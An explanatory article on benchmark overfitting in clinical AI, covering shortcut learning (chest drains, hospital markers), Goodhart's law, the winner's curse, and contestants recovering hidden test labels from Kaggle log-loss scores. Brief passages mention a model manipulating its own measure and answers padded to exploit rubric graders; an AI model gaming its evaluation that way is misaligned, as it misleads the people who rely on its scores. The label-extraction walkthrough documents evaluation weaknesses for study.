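# Benchmark Overfitting in Clinical AI

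## What does it mean for clinical AI to overfit a benchmark?

Clinical AI models read scans, estimate a patient's risk of disease or answer medical questions. Developers compare them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a task and a metric, and a leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their scores on it. A model overfits a benchmark when its score improves but its performance on the clinical task that the benchmark represents doesn't improve to match, or gets worse. The term extends an older idea from statistics, where a model overfits if it fits random noise in its data as well as the underlying pattern.

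*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example, a model that detects collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the test images of NIH-CXR14, a large public dataset. This means that, given one random image with a collapsed lung and one without, the model scored the image with the collapsed lung higher 87% of the time. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains were visible in 80% of the positive cases. The AUROC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one.

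The benchmark score came mostly from patients whose doctors had already found the pneumothorax and put in a chest drain. Clinicians need the model for patients without a drain, because they have not been treated yet and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Newer models also show the pattern, though unevenly. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports together, and five did better on cases with drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of one of those five, MedCLIP, and found only a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812. However, three of the five images they inspected by eye showed a drain despite a "no drain" label.

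### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually split their data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, compare versions and settings on the validation set, and hold back the test set to estimate how the chosen version will do on new cases. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) describe a small chest X-ray model called ChexReason. They drew 3,000 training examples and 500 validation examples from one public collection, then tested the model on 518 examples from Stanford's CheXpert dataset and 488 from the NIH's.

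A test set protects against overfitting only as long as nobody uses it to make choices. A developer who looks at the test score, changes the model and looks again has turned the test set into a second validation set. The same habit can occur in cross-validation, where researchers rotate which part of the data they test on. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) call the habit "overfitting by observer" in *Machine learning for medical imaging*. Adaptive overfitting occurs when repeated choices of this kind inflate a test score.

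Competitions guard against overfitting with two test sets. During the contest, the organisers score entries on one set and show the results on a public leaderboard. They use the other set for a private leaderboard, which decides the winner. In five of eight medical-imaging contests that Varoquaux and Cheplygina studied, the noise between the two sets of scores was larger than the winner's lead over the top tenth of entries.

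Even a private leaderboard's patients commonly come from the same pool as the training data, so a good score may not show that a model works on patients from outside that pool. External validation addresses this by testing the finished model on patients from a hospital or period that played no part in its development. Despite the name, it does not involve the validation set.

### What the metrics measure

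One model tested this way is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses that study as a worked example. Clinicians often apply a threshold of 10%, considering women at or above it for advanced surgery and the rest for a conservative operation.

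| ADNEX estimate | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High risk (10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Low risk (under 10%) | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the model places at high risk (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of women with benign tumours whom it places at low risk (296 of 460, or 64%). Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of women placed at high risk who have cancer (414 of 578, or 72%).

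F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, here 0.82. It does not count the 296 women who were correctly reassured. Treating benign tumours as the "positive" class instead gives an F1 of 0.76 from the same table. Chest X-ray datasets have many labels, so their users often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, which gives a rare disease the same weight as a common one.

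AUROC measures how often a model gives a higher probability of disease to a patient who has it than to one who does not. It depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it requires no threshold. ADNEX gave the higher probability to the woman with cancer in 91% of the 199,640 possible pairs of a woman who had cancer and one who did not.

Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match what happens. ADNEX's probabilities add up to about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer, 23% more than predicted. AUROC cannot detect this kind of error. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. Yet no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, so following the model would mean conservative surgery for every cancer.

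### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. They call the true goal G and its proxy M. For a clinical model, G might be the benefit to patients and M the benchmark score.

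In the regressional form, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky noise. Suppose the true AUROCs of the entries in a contest are normally distributed around 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and chance in the test set adds normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. An entry that scores 0.88 then has an expected true AUROC of 0.865, so half its lead over the average entry is expected to be luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

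The extremal form appears when selection pushes M into a range where its old relation to G no longer holds. Higher sensitivity is usually good for patients, but a developer could raise ADNEX's sensitivity to 100% by calling every tumour high-risk. This would catch the last 20 cancers but lead to 296 additional advanced operations on benign tumours, or almost fifteen for each extra cancer caught. A 10% threshold implies that at most nine unnecessary operations are acceptable to treat one cancer.

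In the causal form, an intervention breaks the link between M and G. Suppose a sepsis model relies on whether a doctor has ordered blood cultures. The order predicts sepsis because the signs of illness that lead to the diagnosis also lead doctors to order cultures. If the hospital then lets the model decide whom to test, orders will reflect the model's output instead of the doctor's independent judgment. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns about a related failure, in which a model performs well by using clues from the care process, but a hospital then uses it before those clues exist.

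The adversarial form requires a second party with aims of its own. A company that uses a model's leaderboard rank to sell it has a reason to train the model on questions that resemble the test, whether or not patients benefit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term more narrowly, for a model that itself manipulates the measure, and judges the models in its experiments too weak to do so.

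*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation, M equals G plus an error, and finds that the damage to expect depends on how the error is distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak, meaning that high scorers are still better on average, but by less than their scores suggest. The law becomes strong if very large errors are common enough (if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal). Among the top scorers, a higher M then goes with a lower G, so picking the top scorer is worse than picking one ranked slightly lower.

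### Four sources of the gap

The four forms of Goodhart's law apply to any measure. For clinical benchmarks, it is more practical to sort the gaps between score and clinical value by what needs to be fixed.

Part of the gap comes from luck and test-set reuse. A model may lead because the test set happened to suit it, or because its developers tried many versions against the same cases. The crudest form of reuse is contamination, where the training data includes the test questions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) examined 56 medical benchmarks for language models and found that their makers had widely failed to address this risk. A larger or fresh test set removes most of this part of the gap.

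New cases from the same source don't solve the problem of shortcuts and label conventions. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being a sign of the disease, such as the chest drain. A label convention is the set of rules by which a dataset turns reports into labels. For instance, CheXpert's labels record when a radiologist's report expresses uncertainty, and the NIH labels do not. A model can learn either and score well wherever it holds. The remedy is to use data from other hospitals or better labels.

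A benchmark can also have sound data but a metric that omits what matters. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's underestimated probabilities, its calibration and sensitivity improved, but F1 and accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. A leaderboard ranked by F1 would have placed the corrected model below the original.

A similar problem arises with language models. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm in what a model tells a patient separately from the harm in what it leaves out. One explanation it offers for the gap between the two is Goodhart's law. If training penalizes harmful statements but seldom penalizes unhelpful silence, only the harmful statements will decline. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, and a preregistered prediction that more intense safety training would go with a larger gap did not hold up. Many medical benchmarks also consist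 of licensing-exam questions. In *Position*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) call on researchers to test experimentally whether such questions measure the real task, a property known as construct validity.

The remaining part is direct exploitation of the test format or the grader. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) notes that a model can solve some image-diagnosis benchmarks from the text alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it can read images. Graders, often other models, mark free-text answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, so an answer that mentions everything may earn points that a short, correct one does not. This category overlaps with shortcuts, since a giveaway phrase in a question is a kind of shortcut too. The difference is that the exam-writer put the phrase there, and it won't be available in a hospital.

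### Three strengths of evidence

The most common evidence for benchmark overfitting is a drop in performance at a new site. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a chest X-ray model whose AUROC was 0.87 on CheXpert, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.74 on the NIH images. A drop alone does not prove overfitting, because the new patients may be harder to diagnose.

For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture model that found 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up only 38 of 643 cases. At a hospital where half the fractures were subtle, the same model's sensitivity would be about 94%. Human readers would probably miss more fractures there too.

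Prevalence alone can have a far larger effect on some metrics. ADNEX's F1 was 0.82 in a group where almost half the women had cancer. At the same sensitivity and specificity, its F1 would be 0.37 in a group where one woman in ten had cancer. The mix of patients can also expose a shortcut. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested a well-known chest X-ray model, CheXNet, on another hospital's patients. The model detected pneumothorax poorly in patients without chest tubes, and its performance improved as the share of patients with tubes rose.

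Sometimes the task changes along with the patients. In *healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite a 61-percentage-point gap between language models' performance in evaluation and in deployment. They attribute such gaps to unstated assumptions in the evaluation that don't hold in deployment. This is a serious flaw in a benchmark, but it can occur without anyone overfitting to it.

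Suppose a model's score at a hospital is its real ability, plus whatever it gains from that hospital's peculiarities (B), minus the difficulty of the patients there (D), plus chance. When the model moves to a new hospital, its ability stays the same. Apart from chance, the drop in its score is the loss in B plus the increase in D, and we can't tell from the drop alone how much each contributed.

A changed ranking is better evidence. If model X beats model Y on the benchmark but loses to it at the new hospital, D cancels out, since both models were tested on the same patients. Chance has to be ruled out first, because a small lead can reverse by luck, and Y may simply perform better on difficult cases. Even a clear reversal does not show that chasing the benchmark score made X worse, because X and Y usually differ in training data, size and design, any of which could be responsible.

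Testing for overfitting requires scoring the same model before and after tuning, both on the benchmark and on outside data. Berger and colleagues did this with ChexReason, whose score rose on the benchmark and fell on the outside dataset. Neither harder patients nor a difference in model design can explain such a result. Although this is the strongest of these comparisons, a single training run may be a fluke. The outside dataset also has its own labeling convention, so a tuned model can lose points there by adopting the benchmark's convention, without any harm to patients.

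## How much of a leaderboard lead is luck?

A benchmark score is an estimate, because another sample of patients from the same hospital would give the same model a somewhat different score. This chance variation, called sampling error, matters most at the top of a leaderboard, where small differences decide the order.

### Sampling error and the winner's curse

Suppose a model diagnoses 80% of patients correctly and its developers test it on 500 patients. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of test cases. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so the model would score between 76.5% and 83.5% on roughly 95% of such test sets.

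Now suppose 100 teams enter a contest on those 500 patients. Every model has a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and the models make their mistakes independently. Their scores will still vary by chance. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so we should expect the leader to score about 84.5%. The extra 4.5 points are all luck, and the model's expected score on new patients is still 80%.

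The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. This is the winner's curse, a case of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A private leaderboard doesn't remove the problem, because the organisers still choose the highest score out of many, so the winner's score probably overstates the model's performance.

Real entries tend to get the same cases wrong, because teams train on the same images and often use the same software. If the sampling errors of any two entries have a correlation of ρ, the leader's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 4.5 points to 1.4. Two models with 80% accuracy would then differ, with one right and the other wrong, on only 16 of the 500 patients, compared with about 160 if they were independent.

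| Test cases | Standard error (points) | Expected excess of the best of 100 independent models | The same, at a correlation of 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Correlation between the models' scores makes their ranking more reliable but does little to make the scores themselves more accurate. If the sample happens to contain more easy patients than usual, every model's score may be a couple of points too high.

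The winner's curse can also affect a whole research literature. Varoquaux and Cheplygina pooled 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its precursor, and found that studies with more subjects tended to report lower accuracy. We would expect this if small studies gave more scattered results and researchers mostly published the high ones. But larger studies also recruit more varied patients, who may be harder to diagnose, so luck is not the only possible explanation. Varoquaux and Cheplygina also warn that researchers keep testing new methods on the same few datasets. This is in effect a contest with no record of how many methods were entered.

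### Leads and noise in eight medical contests

Varoquaux and Cheplygina also compared the size of winning leads with the noise in the eight contests mentioned earlier, all of which ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Five involved detecting or diagnosing disease, and three involved segmentation, which means tracing the outline of an organ or abnormality. The researchers measured "evaluation noise" as the spread of the differences between the entries' public and private scores. They compared it with the "winner gap", the difference in performance between the winning entry and the entry at the top-10% mark.

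The noise was larger than the winner gap in five contests, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding inside the skull. In a sixth, on outlining pneumothorax, scores fell between the public and private sets by more than the winner gap. Varoquaux and Cheplygina place all six in a "diminishing returns" category, because the work that separated the winner from the top-10% mark produced no clear improvement on new data. The winner gap exceeded the noise in the other two contests, on COVID-19 abnormalities and outlining nerves, so those winners had probably made real progress over the entries at the top-10% mark.

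The comparison slightly overstates how much of a winner's lead could be luck. The difference between a model's public and private scores includes sampling error from both test sets, but only the private set's error affects the final result. If the sets are the same size, the difference is about 40% noisier than the private score alone. A lead smaller than the noise may also be real, even though the contest was too small to establish it. Scores in the pneumothorax contest may have fallen because contestants had tuned their models to the public set or because the private set was harder.

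### What repeated feedback adds

The winner's curse would arise even if each team submitted only one model. When teams submit many times and keep whatever raises the public score, they add adaptive overfitting, which can inflate a score much more than luck on a single submission.

If a contestant submits 100 sets of random yes-or-no diagnoses for a test set of 500 patients, the best set will score about 56%, an example of the winner's curse. The contestant can do better by using the other 99 scores as well. Reversing all the answers in each set that scored below 50% makes every set right slightly more often than not. A majority vote of the 100 sets on each patient then combines these small advantages, for an expected score of about 64%. On any other patients, the same procedure has an expected accuracy of 50%. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind and a leaderboard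 design intended to resist it.

A throat cancer contest shows how much a public leaderboard score can overstate a model's performance. Contestants had to predict from CT scans whether a tumour was linked to human papillomavirus (HPV), and could use radiomics, which turns the shape and texture of a tumour on a scan into numbers. Elhalawani, Lin and colleagues (2018) report in *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* that the leader on the public leaderboard had an AUROC of 1.0, a perfect score. The same team finished last on the private leaderboard with 0.52, barely better than guessing. The winner scored 0.92 on the private set.

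The test set had 165 patients, and Kaggle divided it into public and private halves of about 82. Only 14.9% of the patients in the full dataset had HPV-negative tumours, so each half contained about 12 of them. With so few negatives, ranking just one above all the positives instead of below them lowers the AUROC by about 0.08. The organisers also later dropped 27 of the 315 patients because of duplicate images or tumour outlines that did not represent the tumour properly (Elhalawani, Mohamed and colleagues, 2017, *Matched computed tomography segmentation and demographic data for oropharyngeal cancer radiomics challenges*).

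Even so, sampling error alone does not plausibly explain the perfect score. The contest had nine enrolments, and each team could submit twice a day. On a set of this size and mix, a useless model's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.09, so the best of nine such models would be expected to reach only about 0.63. Elhalawani and colleagues conclude that the leading model was probably overfitted. Nobody has established whether the team tuned it to the public scores or worked out some of the answers.

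### Reading the answers from the score

The 2017 Data Science Bowl, a Kaggle contest with $1 million in prizes, asked teams to predict from a chest CT scan whether a patient would develop lung cancer within a year. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that one participant found a way to identify the correct label of all 198 patients in the public test set. The participant shared the method during the contest, and several others used it to get perfect public scores.

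The method relied on the metric, log-loss. For each patient, log-loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The score is the average over all patients, and lower is better. Kaggle showed it to five decimal places.

An example with three patients shows how a contestant can work out labels from the published score. Suppose the contestant submits a cancer probability of 0.4975 for patient A, 0.495 for patient B, 0.49 for patient C and 0.5 for everyone else. The patients at 0.5 add the same amount to the total log loss whether or not they have cancer. The total is 0.01 higher if A has cancer, 0.02 higher if B does and 0.04 higher if C does, so each of the eight possible combinations gives a different total. If the total is 0.05 above its minimum, for example, A and C have cancer and B does not. The published score is the average over 198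 patients, so that 0.05 raises it by 0.00025, which is visible at five decimals. The contestant can then repeat this for other patients, and more extreme probabilities would reveal more labels per submission.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, carried out a similar attack on a cervical cancer screening contest without training any model on the images. The test set had 512 images in three categories. Whitehill recovered up to six labels per submission and had all 512 after fewer than 100 submissions. This gave a log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848, tied with several others. The organisers then based the final result on a larger test set, three-quarters of which was new images. Whitehill's entry gave each category a probability of one third for the new images, and it fell to 225th.

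A fresh final test set of 506 patients also protected the lung cancer contest, since contestants received it only after submitting their models. The recovered labels could still be useful. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) points out that contestants may reverse-engineer public labels to get more training data, or post an unbeatable public score to discourage rivals. The 198 recovered labels would have enlarged the lung cancer training set of 1,397 patients by 14%.

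The public leaderboard was a poor guide to the final result. Among all teams that finished, Yu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.23 between public and final scores, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Among the final top ten it was 0.39. Two of those ten had done worse on the public set than if they had submitted 0.5 for every patient. Leaked labels and the small size of the public set probably each explain part of this mismatch. The final set also contained newer, higher-quality scans, which may have changed how some models ranked.

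Sampling error also matters in the final ranking. The winner's log-loss was 0.39975 and the runner-up's was 0.40117, a difference of 0.00142. If the runner-up had given one patient with cancer a probability of 80% instead of 40%, its score would have improved by 0.00137, almost enough to close the gap.

### How common is adaptive overfitting?

These cases might be rare. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle classification contests from many fields, each with at least 1,000 submissions. A model that had adapted to the public test set should do worse on the private one. The researchers compared the two scores for all submissions and then for the top 10%, where they expected the most overfitting.

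Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in machine-learning contests. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two percentage points and was as likely to favour one set as the other. Five contests had larger gaps. One had not divided its test data at random, and the others had very small test sets. One of these had only 90 public test cases, and another had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people. Among the top submissions to the most popular contests, the gap was at most about one point. A stricter statistical test often detected more deviation than chance would produce, but with very large test sets even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

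The size of the test sets explains much of this result. The contest with the most submissions, 35,247, had 249,344 public test cases. The standard error on a set that large is at most 0.1 points, so even thousands of submissions could gain little from noise. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. The HPV contest had about 82 public cases and the lung cancer contest had 198.

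The reassuring results from Roelofs and colleagues also concern scores, and rankings are less stable. When many teams have nearly equal scores, a little noise can reorder them even if nobody has overfitted, which is why Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study rank changes. Their results are compatible with those of Varoquaux and Cheplygina, because public scores can be almost exactly right without showing which of twenty similar models is best.

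A more recent analysis, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), argues that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. It illustrates this partly with the contests that had the largest average gaps between public and private scores. Because these contests were chosen for their large gaps, they show that such gaps happen but not how often.

Another reassuring example comes from medicine, though from drug development rather than diagnosis. The drug company Novartis held an internal contest to predict whether a drug that had completed phase 2 trials would win approval for a given disease. More than 50 teams submitted about 3,000 models, and the test set had 1,998 drug-disease pairs. Siah, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting drug approvals*, plotted each team's best public score against its private score. The points lay close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, and the researchers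 saw little evidence of overfitting.

That plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the private score was calculated on the whole test set, including the half used for the public score. For a metric that is an average, such as log-loss, the gap between the public and private scores is therefore only half the gap between the public and hidden halves. But the winning team's lead over the organisers' baseline model was too large to attribute to sampling error. The team's AUROC was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.90), and the baseline's was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.82).

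### Claims of superiority in published papers

Contests have a private test set, but most claims that one medical-imaging model beats another come from papers whose authors ran the comparison themselves. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers on classification or segmentation from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this with a significance test. The median lead was 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy for the classifiers, and the median classification test set had 500 images.

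For each paper with enough data, the researchers then estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was in fact at least as good as the first. They call this the probability of a false claim. For classification, it depends on the images that only one of the two methods got right, since images that both got right or both got wrong don't show which method is better.

Suppose method A scores 81% and method B 80% on the same 500 images, and both are right on 67% of them. Then A alone is right on 70 images and B alone on 65. Christodoulou and colleagues start from a prior that favours neither method and update it with counts like these to get a distribution of plausible values for the two methods' true accuracies. They draw many pairs of accuracies from this distribution and count how often B does at least as well as A, which in this example is about 33% of the time.

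The Bayesian figure is the probability that A is no better than B, given the observed lead. The usual p-value is the probability of seeing a lead at least this large if A were no better than B. The two numbers are similar with a neutral prior, but only the Bayesian one is the probability a reader is likely to want.

For segmentation, the researchers used the average Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated how much Dice scores vary from image to image and how strongly two methods' scores are correlated.

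| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers with enough data for the estimate | 43 | 131 |
| Median test set in the wider review (images) | 500 | 62 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

Segmentation papers did better despite their smaller test sets. Each image reveals more about a segmentation method because the outline can be checked at every pixel, whereas a classification gives only one right or wrong answer per image. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that for a one-point lead in accuracy, bringing the probability of a false claim below 5% requires at least 4,000 test images, eight times the median. The example above would need about 7,300.

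The first result means that 86% of the classification claims have more than a 5% chance of being false. A claim counts toward that 86% even if its method has a 94% chance of being better. The chance that a claim is false can't exceed 50%, because the method did score higher. Taken at face value, the shares above 5% and above 30% imply that between 19% and 38% of the classification claims are false, and between 9% and 23% of the segmentation claims. Most of the winning methods probably are better than their nearest rivals, but the papers haven't shown it to the usual standard.

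The higher estimates also depend on an assumption about how often two methods are right on the same images. Papers rarely report this, so the researchers used 67%, the median from their own experiments with other models. Where 67% was impossible, they substituted the nearest possible value. For example, two methods with accuracies of 91% and 90% must both be right on at least 81% of images. At 81%, they never fail on the same image, but real methods usually share some of their failures. With 500 images, the false-claim probability for this pair is just over 30% if both methods are right on 81% of images, and about 16% if both are right on 88%. The researchers checked their conclusions with a higher figure of 83% in place of 67%, but that only lowers the estimate for this pair to 28%. So 58% may be an overestimate of the share of classification papers above the 30% threshold, but a one-point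 lead on 500 images would usually still have a false-claim probability above 5%.

An error in the opposite direction comes from selection. The calculation treats each paper as a single comparison on a fresh test set, but researchers may have tried many versions of their method on the same images and reported the best one. The analysis also accepted some test sets that papers had labelled "validation", which developers normally use to make choices about their methods. Such selection would inflate the reported lead through the winner's curse, which the formula leaves out. Even a probability below 5% applies only to new images of the same kind as those in the test set.

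## Why can a higher score come with worse performance at another hospital?

A larger test set reduces the role of luck, but it can't show whether a model has learned to recognise disease. If the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, a model can score well with features that predict the label only at those hospitals.

### How training picks up shortcuts

To train a model to read X-rays, software shows it an image, compares its predicted probability of disease with the label, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many thousands of images. The error depends only on the prediction and the label, so the adjustments strengthen any pattern in the image that makes the predictions more accurate. A letter that one hospital's technicians place in the corner of each image can improve predictions as much as a hazy patch in the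 lung, and may improve them more, because the letter always looks the same while early pneumonia varies in appearance.

Developers usually draw the training, validation and test sets from one pool of patients, so a shortcut that works on the training set also works on the other two. Keeping the test set private does not prevent this, because the model can use the shortcut on any new patient whose images carry the same marks. Varoquaux and Cheplygina therefore argue that test data must match the patients for whom hospitals would use the model, and that a random sample from the same pool is not enough.

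### A model that only recognises the hospital

Suppose a benchmark pools 1,000 patients from hospital A, where 30% have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 3% do. A model can identify which hospital an image came from but can't detect any signs of disease in the lungs. It gives every patient at A a 30% probability of pneumonia and every patient at B a 3% probability.

The AUROC compares each of the 330 patients who have pneumonia with each of the 1,670 who don't, which makes 551,100 pairs. In 291,000 pairs, the patient with pneumonia is at A and the other is at B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 21,000 pairs, the hospitals are reversed, so the model ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 239,100 pairs are ties between patients at the same hospital, and each counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (291,000 + 119,550) / 551,100, or about 0.75. Within either hospital, every pair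 is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The model is also well calibrated, since 30% of its patients at A and 3% at B do have pneumonia.

A real model would probably combine some diagnostic skill with recognition of the hospital. The table adds two such cases, assuming that the models' scores are normally distributed both among patients with pneumonia and among those without it.

| Model | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within A | AUROC within B |
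|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognises the hospital only | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Some diagnostic skill, and uses the hospital | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| More diagnostic skill, and ignores the hospital | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A leaderboard based on the pooled score would put the second model five points ahead of the third, even though the third is better for patients at both hospitals.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

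*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar situation in real data. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained the same kind of neural network as CheXNet on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each version on patients who were not in its training data.

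| Training data | AUROC, NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but at each hospital it did about as well as the model trained only on that hospital's data. Its high pooled score came largely from telling the hospitals apart, since ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.861.

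The model trained on pooled data scored 0.815 in Indiana, the highest of the three scores there, so pooling the data did not make it worse. Only 39 of the Indiana images had a pneumonia label, so that figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). The comparison shows that the benchmark score overstated the model's ability, but it does not show that the shortcut did harm.

A second experiment comes closer to showing harm. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals while keeping overall prevalence at 5%. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The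 gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be due to chance, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

Many parts of an image can reveal which hospital it came from. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but cropping out the tokens would not remove the shortcut. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

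Using images from a single hospital would not remove the link between scanner and diagnosis. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their images apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so knowing the scanner helped predict the label.

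### COVID-19 and the worst case

In the two-hospital example, the shortcut raises the score more when the difference in prevalence is larger. If every patient at A has the disease and nobody at B does, a model that only recognises the hospital has a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Many early COVID-19 datasets had this structure, because researchers combined a new collection of positive images with an older collection of negative ones.

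In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models on a dataset like those behind several published models. It combined 408 COVID-positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The models did well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

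The drop in performance remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because a laboratory test had confirmed the Spanish patients' infections, so some patients may have had normal-looking lungs and been harder to diagnose. Simpler models had a similar drop, so it did not depend on a particular network design.

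In one pair of images, the researchers also swapped the left-right markers between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop in performance in Spain, because only the markers changed and the patients' lungs stayed the same.

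The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked, reported that multiple hospitals had deployed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net. It was unclear whether the hospitals used it for patient care or only for research.

Better data collection can remove some of these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists. The same tests found neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals. However, DeGrave and colleagues also saw a large drop in performance when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first dataset. The Spanish images all came from one region, but the positive and negative ones still came from separate collections.

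### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

External validation can expose a model's reliance on markers specific to one hospital, because those markers don't help it make predictions elsewhere. Reliance on chest drains is harder to detect because doctors everywhere use them, so a model that relies on drains may keep its score at a new hospital.

In the study of drains by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the model's alarms also had a lower precision for patients without a drain (0.60) than for patients with one (0.90). Zech and colleagues had warned that in an emergency department, such a model might clear patients with a collapsed lung because they had no drain yet.

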